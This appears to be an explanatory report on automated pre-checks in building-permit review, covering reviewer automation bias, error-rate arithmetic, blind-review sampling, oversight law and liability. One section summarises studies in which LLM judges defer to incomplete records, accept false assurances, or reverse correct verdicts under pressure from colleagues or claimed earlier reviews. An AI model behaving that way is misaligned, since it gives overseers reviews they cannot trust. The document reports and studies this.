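The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the opinions of Seattle's staff. In a focus group after the CivCheck trial, participants listed the risks of relying too much on checklists. According to the City of Seattle, one was "reviewers focusing only on listed items". CivCheck's 67 compliance checks include the width of a staircase but none of the city's tree rules, so a reviewer who looked only at the listed items could overlook the tree rules even if every verdict were right.

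Another reviewer expected the opposite, writing that the tool helps to "quickly identify common minor corrections" and leaves more time for complicated code issues. Both reviewers could be right, because the effect may vary between colleagues or with one person's workload. The comment also shows that staff may use the tool in their own reviews, even though the city designed it for applicants.

Seattle's trial couldn't settle the disagreement, because reviewers finished their own work before they saw CivCheck's verdicts. The city could instead give two groups of reviewers the same plans, show CivCheck's report to only one group, and count the real violations each group finds of rules the tool doesn't check. The group with the report should find more of these violations if the tool frees up reviewers' attention, and fewer if it narrows their attention.

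## Does human review after an automated check catch what the check missed?

A pre-check removes some violations before reviewers open the plans, so a permit office can still approve fewer bad designs than before even if its reviewers become somewhat less attentive. How much attention they can lose before that benefit disappears depends largely on how many violations fall under rules the checker tests.

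### How much attention can an office afford to lose?

Suppose a year's house applications contain 100 violations. The checker covers the rules that 60 of them break, and it misses 13% of those 60. Applicants fix everything it flags. Reviewers working without the checker miss 20% of violations.

The coverage and the checker's miss rate are similar to the results of Seattle's intake test. In its time estimates, the City of Seattle also assumes that applicants fix every flagged error. The 20% miss rate for reviewers is invented, because the trials described earlier do not report one for plan reviewers.

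Without the checker, 20 violations get through. With it, applicants fix 52.2 violations (60 × 0.87) and 47.8 reach the reviewers: 40 that the checker doesn't test for and 7.8 that it wrongly passes. If reviewers still miss 20%, about 10 get through, half as many as before. If they become less careful, more get through, and the total is back to 20 when they miss about 42% of what remains (20 ÷ 47.8).

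The same calculation works for other tools. Write *h* for the reviewers' unaided miss rate, *c* for the share of violations the checker covers and *m* for its miss rate. The share of violations that reaches the reviewers is 1 − *c* × (1 − *m*), so the tool stops helping when their miss rate reaches:

break-even miss rate = *h* ÷ (1 − *c* × (1 − *m*))

The next table varies the coverage and keeps the other assumptions.

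| Violations covered | Violations that reach reviewers | Get through if reviewers still miss 20% | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.6 | 16.5 | 24% |
| 40% | 65.2 | 13.0 | 31% |
| 60% | 47.8 | 9.6 | 42% |
| 80% | 30.4 | 6.1 | 66% |
| 95% | 17.4 | 3.5 | None |

At 20% coverage, the tool's benefit disappears if reviewers' miss rate rises from 20% to 24%. At 95% coverage, so few violations remain that fewer would get through than before even if reviewers caught none of them. An office with a low-coverage tool therefore needs its reviewers to stay almost as careful as they were without it.

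A high miss rate has the same effect as low coverage. Seattle's plan review test narrowed the checker's miss rate only to between about 19% and 73%. At 60% coverage, the break-even point is 39% with the lower miss rate and 24% with the higher one.

### What happens to the second inspector

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested a similar situation by having 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first three quarters of the task but left out five defects in the last quarter. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students checking after the robot found 3.3.

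If plan reviewers' miss rate also doubled, they would miss a little over 40% of the remaining violations in the worked example. About 20 would get through, as many as without the tool. The two figures match by coincidence, and a small study of students doing an unfamiliar visual task is not enough to predict how trained reviewers will behave. But the study shows that a drop in detection large enough to cancel the tool's benefit is realistic.

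The images were blurred except in a small window that each student moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record where and for how long everyone looked. Both groups took their time and examined nearly the whole surface, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot paid less attention to what they saw, a change that wouldn't show up in a log of reviewing time.

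People may stay more alert when they review after a weaker tool. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found that people did not reduce their effort when they inspected after a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can even make people try harder. The riskiest checker may therefore be one that is nearly always right about a small part of the code, because reviewers learn to trust it even though it leaves most of the violations for them to find.

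Reviewers might also miss a larger share of violations just because violations have become rarer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Only about 1% of the patients screened in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

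That was a fiftyfold difference in frequency, while the checker in the worked example only halves the number of violations, so its effect should be much smaller. The radiologists also knew that the later session was a test. Even without the checker, violations are probably rare enough that reviewers miss some of them for this reason. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most 10% of images contain one.

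It also matters which rules the reviewers neglect. If they ignored every rule the checker tests but examined the others as carefully as before, they would let through the 7.8 false passes plus eight of the 40 untested violations. That makes 15.8, which is still better than 20. Skipping the tested rules does no harm overall as long as the checker misses a smaller share of violations of those rules than the reviewers would have. With a checker that missed 41% of those violations, almost 33 violations in total would get through.

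### What a pass tells the reviewer

Applicants who use a pre-check can revise their plans until the report shows no failures, which changes where the remaining violations are. Suppose the 100 violations are spread over 2,000 checks, half of them on rules the checker tests.

| | Violated before the pre-check | Violated after applicants revise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 checks on tested rules | 6% (60) | 0.8% (7.8) |
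| 1,000 checks on untested rules | 4% (40) | 4% (40) |

A passed check is good evidence that a submission follows the tested rule, but almost no evidence that it follows the others. The tested rules were more likely to be broken before the pre-check, but afterwards the untested rules are five times as likely to be broken as the tested ones. Lot coverage, the most common zoning error in Seattle's sample, is therefore now one of the less useful places for a reviewer to start.

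Revision also hides evidence of how careful an applicant was. An applicant who gets the lot coverage, building height and stairs wrong in her first draft has probably made other mistakes too. Once she corrects those three, her report looks the same as that of an architect who passed on the first attempt. The reviewer could judge her care better from the first report than from the final one.

The violations that remain are probably harder to find, since checkers tend to cover rules with clear measurements. Reviewers who miss 20% of violations on average might miss 10% of violations of the rules the tool tests and 35% of the others. With the tool, they would then let through about 15 violations, rather than the 10 in the original example, even if they worked as carefully as before. Their miss rates could rise by only about a third before the benefit disappeared, whereas in the original example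 they could double. The break-even formula therefore overstates this margin when a tool removes mostly easy violations.

#### Designing to the check

Applicants may also start to design plans to pass the checker. Much of this is desirable, because an architect who learns the lot coverage limit from a pre-check will draw compliant plans next time. But a correction can break a rule the checker doesn't test. For example, a builder might move a garage to fix a failed setback (the required distance from the property line) and put its foundation too close to a protected tree. If one in ten corrections broke an untested rule, the 52.2 corrections would add about five violations, none of which would appear in the checker's report.

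An applicant might also change the drawing without changing the building. If the software reads a deck's height from a label, changing the label is easier than lowering the deck. Less deliberately, an applicant might run the same plans again and hope for a better result, which can work if an LLM reads the drawings. If a checker misses a violation 13% of the time and its results vary independently between runs, the chance of at least one pass rises to 24% after two runs and 34% after three.

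These are possibilities, not measured effects. Seattle's trial couldn't have revealed them, because no applicant used the tool.

### One mistake in every application

Reviewers' mistakes vary from person to person, while an automated checker with a wrongly encoded rule repeats the same mistake in every application. If ten reviewers each handle 100 house applications a year, and each has a 10% chance of misunderstanding the rule on decks, then on average one reviewer gets it wrong and 100 applications receive a faulty check. If a single checker handles all 1,000 applications and has the same 10% chance of getting the rule wrong, the average is also 100, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

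Applicants make this worse, because architects who see the same wrong limit in every report will begin to design to it, and an occasional mistake becomes standard practice. But a city can correct the rule once for everybody and rerun the check on old applications to find the affected houses, which it can't do when the error is one reviewer's misunderstanding.

Human review protects against missed violations only if reviewers and the checker tend to miss different ones. The checker misses 7.8 of the 60 violations under tested rules. If reviewers miss a random fifth of those 7.8, fewer than two get through. But if blurred drawings and ambiguous rules cause both to miss the same violations, nearly all 7.8 could get through, even though reviewers still miss only a fifth of violations overall.

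### Where the saved time goes

A city can use the time that automated checks save to study harder questions, or it can employ fewer reviewers and approve applications sooner. Counts of corrections don't show which has happened, and that includes the 67% drop in Honolulu reported in the City of Honolulu's *City earns national AI 50 award for innovative permit review technology*.

In the worked example, reviewers find 80 violations without the tool and 38 with it, a 52% drop. A 67% drop could mean that Honolulu's tool removes more violations than the one in the example, or that it removes the same 52% and reviewers now miss about 45% of the rest, which is past the break-even point.

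Fewer rounds of review also mean fewer chances to notice a problem. If reviewers read the plans afresh in each of three rounds and miss 58.5% of the remaining violations each time, they miss 20% of all violations (0.585³).

| | Rounds | Share missed | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 3 | 20% | 20 |
| With the tool | 3 | 20% | 10 |
| With the tool | 2 | 34% | 16 |
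| With the tool | 1 | 58.5% | 28 |

In this example, cutting review from three rounds to one is worse than having no tool. Real reviewers probably spend much of the later rounds confirming corrections, so the loss would be smaller. But the City of Seattle calls the first round "low-value" because reviewers often catch simpler errors in it, and the city removes a whole round in its broad time estimate. It hasn't measured what else reviewers notice during that round.

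In Denver, Peek wants staff to spend the saved time on more complicated projects, according to Colorado Politics. But the department has fewer people to do that work after staff cuts, which followed a citywide budget deficit and weren't caused by the tool. PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* argues that the smaller staff strengthens the case for tools that reduce paperwork without new hiring. The mayor has also promised decisions within 180 days, with refunds of up to $10,000 in some cases where the city is late, so much of the saved time will probably go toward meeting that deadline.

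Seattle expects that a full rollout of the tool would also require one full-time product manager at first, then half to three quarters of a position, plus occasional help from subject experts. Those experts are probably among the reviewers who are best at finding difficult violations.

### Do reviewers keep their skills?

Routine checks also train reviewers. A new reviewer who checks lot coverage by hand learns to read the plans and may notice a badly placed tree while doing so. In the worked example, the number of violations she could encounter under tested rules falls from 60 to about eight. She will have less experience to rely on if the software fails or a design is unusual.

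A new reviewer might become better at the rest of the job if the office gives her time to study drainage or structural calculations in her first year instead of measuring yards. Experienced reviewers already know how to do the routine checks, so any loss of skill would probably appear first among people who join after the tool arrives. An office could take years to notice, because its senior staff would still be catching the difficult cases. None of the permit trials described here ran long enough to measure this.

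The Seattle Medium reports that the Seattle mayor's order on permitting also includes AI-guided training for new reviewers on rules that people frequently misunderstand. This could help with the rules that cause the most disagreement. But if the training and the checker share a wrong interpretation of a rule, new reviewers will learn to agree with the checker's false passes.

### Would a second AI reviewer help?

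A city could have an LLM read the plans after the checker and before the human reviewer. Unlike the checker, the LLM could try to check rules that nobody has encoded. If it found half of the 47.8 remaining violations and applicants fixed them, reviewers who missed 20% of the rest would let through about five. This assumes that the violations the LLM misses are no harder for people to find, and that the LLM doesn't just accept the checker's results.

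Adding more models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between pairs of models on questions that both got wrong, and more agreement among the more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

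*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of questions. A city would do better to send disagreements between models to a person than to let the majority decide, though this would also produce more false alarms.

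#### AI reviewers that trust the first result

LLMs, like people, can also defer to an earlier result. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models to check answers that cited technical standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. The models could identify the replaced standards from descriptions of the old and new documents. In some runs, they also received an incomplete record of replacements. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations they caught when the record lacked the relevant replacement and listed the old standard as still in force.

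| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it. They also caught fewer outdated citations when the record contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. An LLM that reads a permit report that lists no violations could likewise overlook violations of rules the checker never tested. Shah and colleagues tested one kind of error in one collection of documents and don't claim that all LLM judges defer to records.

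In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) had an AI auditor trace faults in a simulated supply chain. In one set of tests, when none of the AI agents along the chain had named the step where the fault began, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases from their reports and 60.3% from the original documents. Removing the agents' conclusions from the reports raised the auditor's accuracy to 45.2% where those conclusions were wrong, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% where they were right. On those figures, hiding earlier conclusions improves overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. In a second simulation, of software delivery, hiding them did not clearly reduce accuracy.

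It isn't yet clear whether a false pass or a false fail would mislead an AI reviewer more. In Liu and Gao (2026), *Trusting the Tool*, LLMs looked for security flaws in code using notes from another program. False assurances that the code was safe lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model rejected 76% of the false assurances when asked to verify each note separately, so its main problem was that it normally didn't check them. Adding this step improved that model's audits, but another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

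In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on four of five sets of tasks, where false claims that work had failed changed more correct verdicts than false claims that it had succeeded. Their AI judges could run code and inspect files, yet a false claim about an earlier review overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. The two Claude models made most of their reversals after investigating and reaching the right conclusion. An AI reviewer with access to the plans may therefore still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them. For one model, an instruction not to defer cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5% but also cut useful corrections from 30% to 12%.

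Human colleagues can sway an AI reviewer too. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), LLMs played a senior associate on an audit team, and other people in the scenario disputed their estimates without offering new evidence. The models changed their estimates under pressure from superiors, peers and a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not do so for the client's finance chief. If the same holds in permit offices, an AI reviewer might keep a valid objection when an applicant disputes it but drop it when a plan reviewer does. The file would still record two reviews, although the plan reviewer's judgment alone had decided the result.

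## What safeguards are proposed or required, and do they work?

A permit office can have its reviewers judge the plans before they open the checker's report, because a second opinion is most useful when the person giving it hasn't seen the first.

### Reviewing before seeing the verdict

The office would hold back the pre-check report until the reviewer has recorded her own result for each rule. The software would then list the rules where the two results differ, and she would recheck the plans to settle each one. Seattle used this order in its plan review test, though mainly to get a fair comparison.

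Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they see a suggestion. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites two studies, one of them by Green, in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary decision, though neither study involved building plans.

The drawback is that the reviewer saves no time on any rule she checks first. That is acceptable for a pre-check, where most of the savings come from applicants correcting their plans before they file. But it would defeat the purpose of a tool like SimplifAI, which is meant to spare nuclear engineers some of the reading. An office could compromise by reviewing only the subjects where mistakes are most dangerous this way, such as fire exits and stairs.

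A reviewer may still abandon a correct answer when she sees that the checker's result differs from hers. If the software saves both her first and final answers, the office can later count how often she changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the checker's result, and how often she changed a right answer to a wrong one.

### What the report shows

Once the city has a full list of the rules that apply, listing the ones nobody checked takes almost no work. "Uncertain" results take more work because a person has to resolve each one, and they help only if the checker marks the cases it would otherwise be likely to get wrong.

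Suppose a checker records 1,000 passes, 30 of them wrong, and the vendor sets it to mark the 100 least certain as "uncertain". At three minutes each, reviewers need five hours to check those 100. If the checker's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, they will find about three of the 30 false passes. If its confidence is a good guide, they might find 20. A city can find out by counting how many "uncertain" results are violations and comparing that rate with the rate in a sample of the confident passes. None of the cities described earlier appears to have published such a count.

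Linking each verdict to the clause and sheet it is based on takes little extra work, since the software has to locate a value before it can use it. The City of Seattle cites this kind of transparency as a reason for choosing CivCheck, whose users can see the logic behind a suggestion and override it.

However, research on explanations gives some reason for caution. Green cites studies in which explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions, and others in which they made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, people's trust rose even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's errors when they could see how it worked.

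A sentence such as "the deck is 30 inches high, which is below the 36-inch limit, so it does not count" carries the same risk, because it is just as convincing if the deck is really 40 inches high. A link that opens the side view at the right dimension should be safer, since the reviewer sees the evidence itself. That is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing on plan reviewers. A link also can't show that the checker applied the wrong rule to the right number or missed a second deck.

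### Track records and planted errors

Reviewers would know better which passes to doubt if the report gave the checker's record on each rule, such as "missed 3 of 20 confirmed violations". Several studies that Green cites found that people are otherwise bad at judging an algorithm's accuracy, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice.

It is difficult to collect enough violations to measure a checker's miss rate precisely. A checker that missed three of 20 has an observed miss rate of 15%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The City of Seattle reports that staff in its focus group pointed to years of old correction letters as an underused source of data. A city could run the checker on the original plans behind those letters and, within weeks, build a record of how well it catches common violations. The city would have to start again whenever the vendor changed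 the model or the rule. A very good record could also do harm if reviewers stopped looking for violations themselves because of it.

Besides the checker's track record, an office needs to know whether its reviewers catch the checker's mistakes, which it can test with planted errors. A senior employee takes an approved set of plans, changes a dimension so that the design breaks a rule, attaches a report that wrongly passes the design, and puts the file in a reviewer's normal queue. After the review, the office tells the reviewer about the planted error and withdraws the file. Evans and colleagues used much the same method when they added mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's regular cases.

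It is important to tell reviewers afterwards when the tool was wrong, because otherwise they may never find out, as probably happened in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment. Feedback probably won't be enough on its own, though, because research that Green cites found that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

If reviewers miss 12 of 30 planted violations, their miss rate is 40%, with a plausible range of 23% to 59%. That would be enough to show a serious problem but not to compare individual reviewers. At an assumed four hours per review, the test would take 120 hours plus the time to prepare the plans. Staff may resent the test, so the office should use the results to judge its procedures, not to discipline individuals. The office should also keep the planted cases from the vendor. The Executive Office of the President's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of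 AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) encourages US federal agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

### How many blind reviews does a city need?

The most thorough safeguard is a blind review of a random sample of applications, in which a second reviewer checks each one against every applicable rule without seeing the automated checker's report or the first reviewer's comments. Unlike planted errors, this shows how often the checker and the first reviewer both miss real violations.

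Suppose false passes have long made up 2% of a checker's results, and the city wants to know whether a software update has raised the figure to 5%. (In Seattle's trial it was 6.4%.) The usual formula for the number of checks to review is:

*n* = (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old rate, 0.02, and *p*₁ is the new one, 0.05. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the city an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The city needs about 190 checks.

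Based on an exact calculation, the city would review 200 checks and investigate if eight or more are false passes. If the false-pass rate is still 2%, the city should find about four, with about a 5% chance of finding eight or more. If the rate has risen to 5%, it should find about ten, with about a 79% chance of finding eight or more.

Seattle's trial averaged 22 checks per application, so 200 checks would take about nine applications. That sample is large enough only if errors are independent, but a single badly scanned plan might cause five false passes. To allow for such clusters, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of checks per application and *r* is the correlation between errors in the same application. With *k* at 22 and *r* at 0.1, the sample has to be 3.1 times as large. The 0.1 is a guess, which the city could replace with a measured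 value after its first round of reviews.

| Assumptions | Checks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and the city already knows the old rate | 200 | 9 |
| Errors cluster within applications | 620 | 28 |
| Errors cluster, and blind reviewers miss a fifth of the false passes | 775 | 35 |
| Errors cluster, and the city has to measure the old rate as well | 1,430 before and 1,430 after | 65 before and 65 after |

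A city that already has a baseline would therefore need roughly 30 to 35 blind reviews. At four hours each, 35 reviews would take 140 hours, or a little under a month of one employee's time. A department that handles 1,000 house applications a year can spare that time, but a small town would find it difficult. Several towns could pool their samples if they use the same version of the same product and have similar rules.

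The sample measures only the average across all rules. Suppose an update breaks one of the 22 checks, so that the checker passes every violation of that rule, and 10% of applications violate it. The overall rate of false passes would rise by less than half a percentage point, and the city would probably not notice. Rerunning labelled test cases after each update is a much better way to find such faults. The rate can also rise because applicants submit worse plans, so the city should record both the number of real violations and the number the checker missed.

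### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Most laws require only that a person be involved, and few require anything as specific as a blind review. Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

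Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make matters worse. People are unreliable at spotting an algorithm's errors, and they often override it when it is right. Oversight is also hard because agencies generally buy an algorithm on the grounds that it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its work. Requiring oversight therefore doesn't fix a flawed tool, but it reassures politicians and the public enough for an agency to adopt one.

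Requiring human review also shifts the blame to the reviewer. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a city might buy a checker without knowing its miss rate and assure its council that staff review every application. If a reviewer then overlooks a false pass, the city can blame her, although she didn't choose the tool or set her own workload.

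Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before they use it. An agency would publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can really oversee it, based on experiments with staff like its own. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

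Green would give the algorithm a larger role where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

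A well-tested lot-coverage check would belong in the top left cell, where SolarAPP+ already roughly fits. Green warns that too much human involvement in that cell could even make decisions worse. Two questions belong on the right: whether a site needs a survey when all the work is inside an existing basement, and which accidents a reactor's safety analysis should cover.

Green's evidence comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up the answer. Overseeing a checker may be easier, at least for measurable rules, because a plan reviewer can measure the deck. The research is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the later review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign that judges defer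 too much.

Besides supervising the software, permit reviewers are the only people who check the rules that nobody has encoded, so a city needs them even if they never catch a false pass. Green doesn't propose removing people from the process, but his argument is weaker where most of their work is outside the tool's scope.

Green's approval step may not guarantee much scrutiny either. Denver's elected council approved its CivCheck contract after a committee heard an unexplained claim of "99% alignment" with reviewers. A public vote helps only if the members know what to ask for, so the published evidence is probably the most valuable part of his proposal.

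Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite Green but suggest a way to strengthen the duty of human oversight instead of abandoning it. They argue that European law requires oversight to be effective, so a company must do more than warn users about automation bias. On this reading, a regulator could demand evidence that a safeguard works, which would answer much of Green's complaint. But even when oversight is effective, agency leaders and vendors can still use it to shift blame to someone else.

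### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this is the only psychological bias the act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named.

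Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a city that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier consider this a mismatch because the deployer controls some of the main causes of the bias, including workload. They argue that the deployer should share the duty.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might study the instructions given to staff or check time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions. But the circuit-board experiment suggested that time stamps could fail to reveal overreliance.

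Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider that fears a fine might overcorrect, designing its system so that overseers reject too many correct results. Reviewers in a permit office might then disregard correct passes, which would harm both the city and its applicants.

#### Does it cover permit and licence checking?

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside certification under EU safety law. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

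The entry closest to a permit checker covers AI that evaluates whether a person is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples such as unemployment benefits, social housing and home care, but no permits or licences, and permission to build a house isn't normally a form of public assistance. Reactor and drug applications are even further from this entry, because it concerns individuals and the applicants are usually companies. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the running of services such as electricity supply, and a program that reviews an application is not such a component.

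Ordinary permit and licence checking is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, so Article 14 wouldn't protect against automation bias there. This isn't settled, because the classification guidelines are still a draft and the European Commission says their examples are not exhaustive.

If the EU did add permits to the list, keeping a human reviewer wouldn't exempt a city, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The European Commission treats software that flags benefit applications for investigation as high-risk even though a person handles the case after that. It exempts software that only summarizes medical reports, provided the official also reads the relevant parts. By analogy, software that searches for missing forms might be exempt as a "narrow procedural task", but software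 that decides whether a plan meets lot coverage limits probably would not be.

The high-risk rules haven't taken effect yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Existing systems intended for public authorities must in any event comply by August 2, 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

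An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may matter more to a city that automates its decisions. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It could well cover a program that refuses a homeowner's permit by itself. European data protection authorities say that token human involvement, such as an employee just clicking "confirm", is not enough to avoid the rule.

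### US federal rules

Federal memorandum M-25-21 on AI has applied since April 2025 to all executive agencies, including independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

The Executive Office of the President gave agencies a year, until April 3, 2026, to put seven practices in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies must test the tool before they deploy it. If the vendor won't reveal the code, they must still test the tool, for example by submitting questions and examining the answers. They must also write an impact assessment and have an employee who didn't help develop the tool review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The other practices are monitoring the tool, training its users, providing suitable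 human oversight, offering appeals and collecting feedback.

The memorandum comes closer to Green's proposal than the EU's awareness duty does, because an agency has to justify the tool before using it. But it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require blind reviews, so an agency could comply without learning the tool's miss rate.

It is unclear whether SimplifAI or Elsa counts as high-impact. Both could affect public safety, and under the memorandum AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agencies could argue that neither tool qualifies, because their experts' analysis is the main basis for a licence or an approval. That argument is persuasive when SimplifAI finds an old document, but less so when it assigns a section of an application to light review, because its output may then be the main reason nobody studies that section closely.

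Small, short pilots can skip the seven practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and many of the NRC's projects are still pilots. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. Systems that follow only human-written rules don't count as AI, so a federal version of SolarAPP+ could approve applications automatically without following any of these practices.

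The memorandum doesn't bind cities. A city that buys a checker with a HUD grant is probably not covered either, because it uses the software for its own decisions and not on HUD's behalf.

### City policies

Seattle's 2025–2026 AI Plan, one of the more detailed local policies, requires a pilot to meet "acceptable accuracy thresholds", including the results of audits for bias and hallucination (an AI model's invention of facts). At least 80% of users should also find business value in the tool, and all users must learn the city's AI policies.

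In its CivCheck report, the City of Seattle gives accuracy figures but doesn't state the threshold they had to reach, and its section on technical performance includes no hallucination audit. The targets for users are more precise. Of the 14 staff surveyed, 86% agreed with at least one statement about the tool's business value. But staff approval is weak evidence of how many violations a checker misses. A useful threshold might be that the tool catches at least 90% of confirmed violations of each rule, in a sample of at least 60.

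The city ran the trial under a risk acceptance agreement with CivCheck, partly because the company had no third-party certifications. Before the next pilot, CivCheck must pass a new security review and an updated AI review. These reviews would be a good time for the city to ask for a miss rate.

### Who answers for a wrong pass?

Suppose the checker reads the 40-inch deck of the invented Seattle house as 30 inches, the reviewer accepts the pass, and the owner builds the house. The house covers 2,640 square feet, 140 more than the law allows. If a neighbour complains and the city orders the owner to remove part of the deck, someone has to pay for the removal.

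The owner usually pays first. Under Section R105.4 of the International Residential Code, the model code for houses in most of the United States, a permit does not approve a violation of the code or of any other local ordinance. She might recover the money from her architect or builder if they were careless or broke their contract. An architect who answers that the city's software passed the design has a weak defence if the city told applicants to verify the results themselves, as Toronto does.

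Suing the city is difficult in Washington State, where the supreme court held in *Taylor v. Stevens County* (1988) that local governments owe individual owners no general duty to make sure that buildings comply with the code. That duty rests with the applicants, builders and developers. The court recognized exceptions, including one for an official who wrongly answers an applicant's specific question when the applicant is entitled to rely on the answer. An applicant might argue that a pre-check verdict is such an answer. Courts don't appear to have decided this, and a prominent disclaimer would make it harder to show that the applicant was entitled to rely on the verdict.

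Canadian cities are more exposed to liability. In *Ingles v. Tutkaluk Construction* (2000), the Supreme Court of Canada held Toronto liable for a negligent inspection. A contractor had strengthened a house's foundations before the first inspection, and later work hid the result. The inspector accepted the contractor's assurance that the work was sound instead of digging down to look. The court decided that once the city chose to inspect, it had to use reasonable care. A reviewer who accepts an automated pass without opening the drawings is somewhat like that inspector. This may help explain why Toronto limits its liability for the pre-check to $100. The limit is in an agreement with the applicant, so it might not stop a claim by a later buyer or an injured visitor.

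A vendor's liability depends mainly on its contract with the city. The owner has no contract with the vendor unless she accepted its terms to use the tool, and those terms may exclude claims against the vendor. In the EU, a 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and will apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. People will be able to claim for injury or property damage caused by defective software, but not for a purely financial loss such as the cost of removing a deck. Fines under the AI Act wouldn't compensate the owner either.

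In nuclear licensing, the applicant remains responsible for what it submits. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information an applicant gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects, with no exception for text drafted by an AI tool. If a draft from Gordian mixed up a safety limit and an operating range, and the applicant filed it uncorrected, the applicant would violate the rule.

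Cities can settle some of these questions in advance in their contracts with vendors. For example, the vendor could agree to pay for corrections when it encoded a rule wrongly, and the city could accept responsibility for rules it approved or failed to update. To prove who made a mistake, the city would need the original report, the software version and the reviewer's first answer, so it should keep them for at least as long as an owner can sue.
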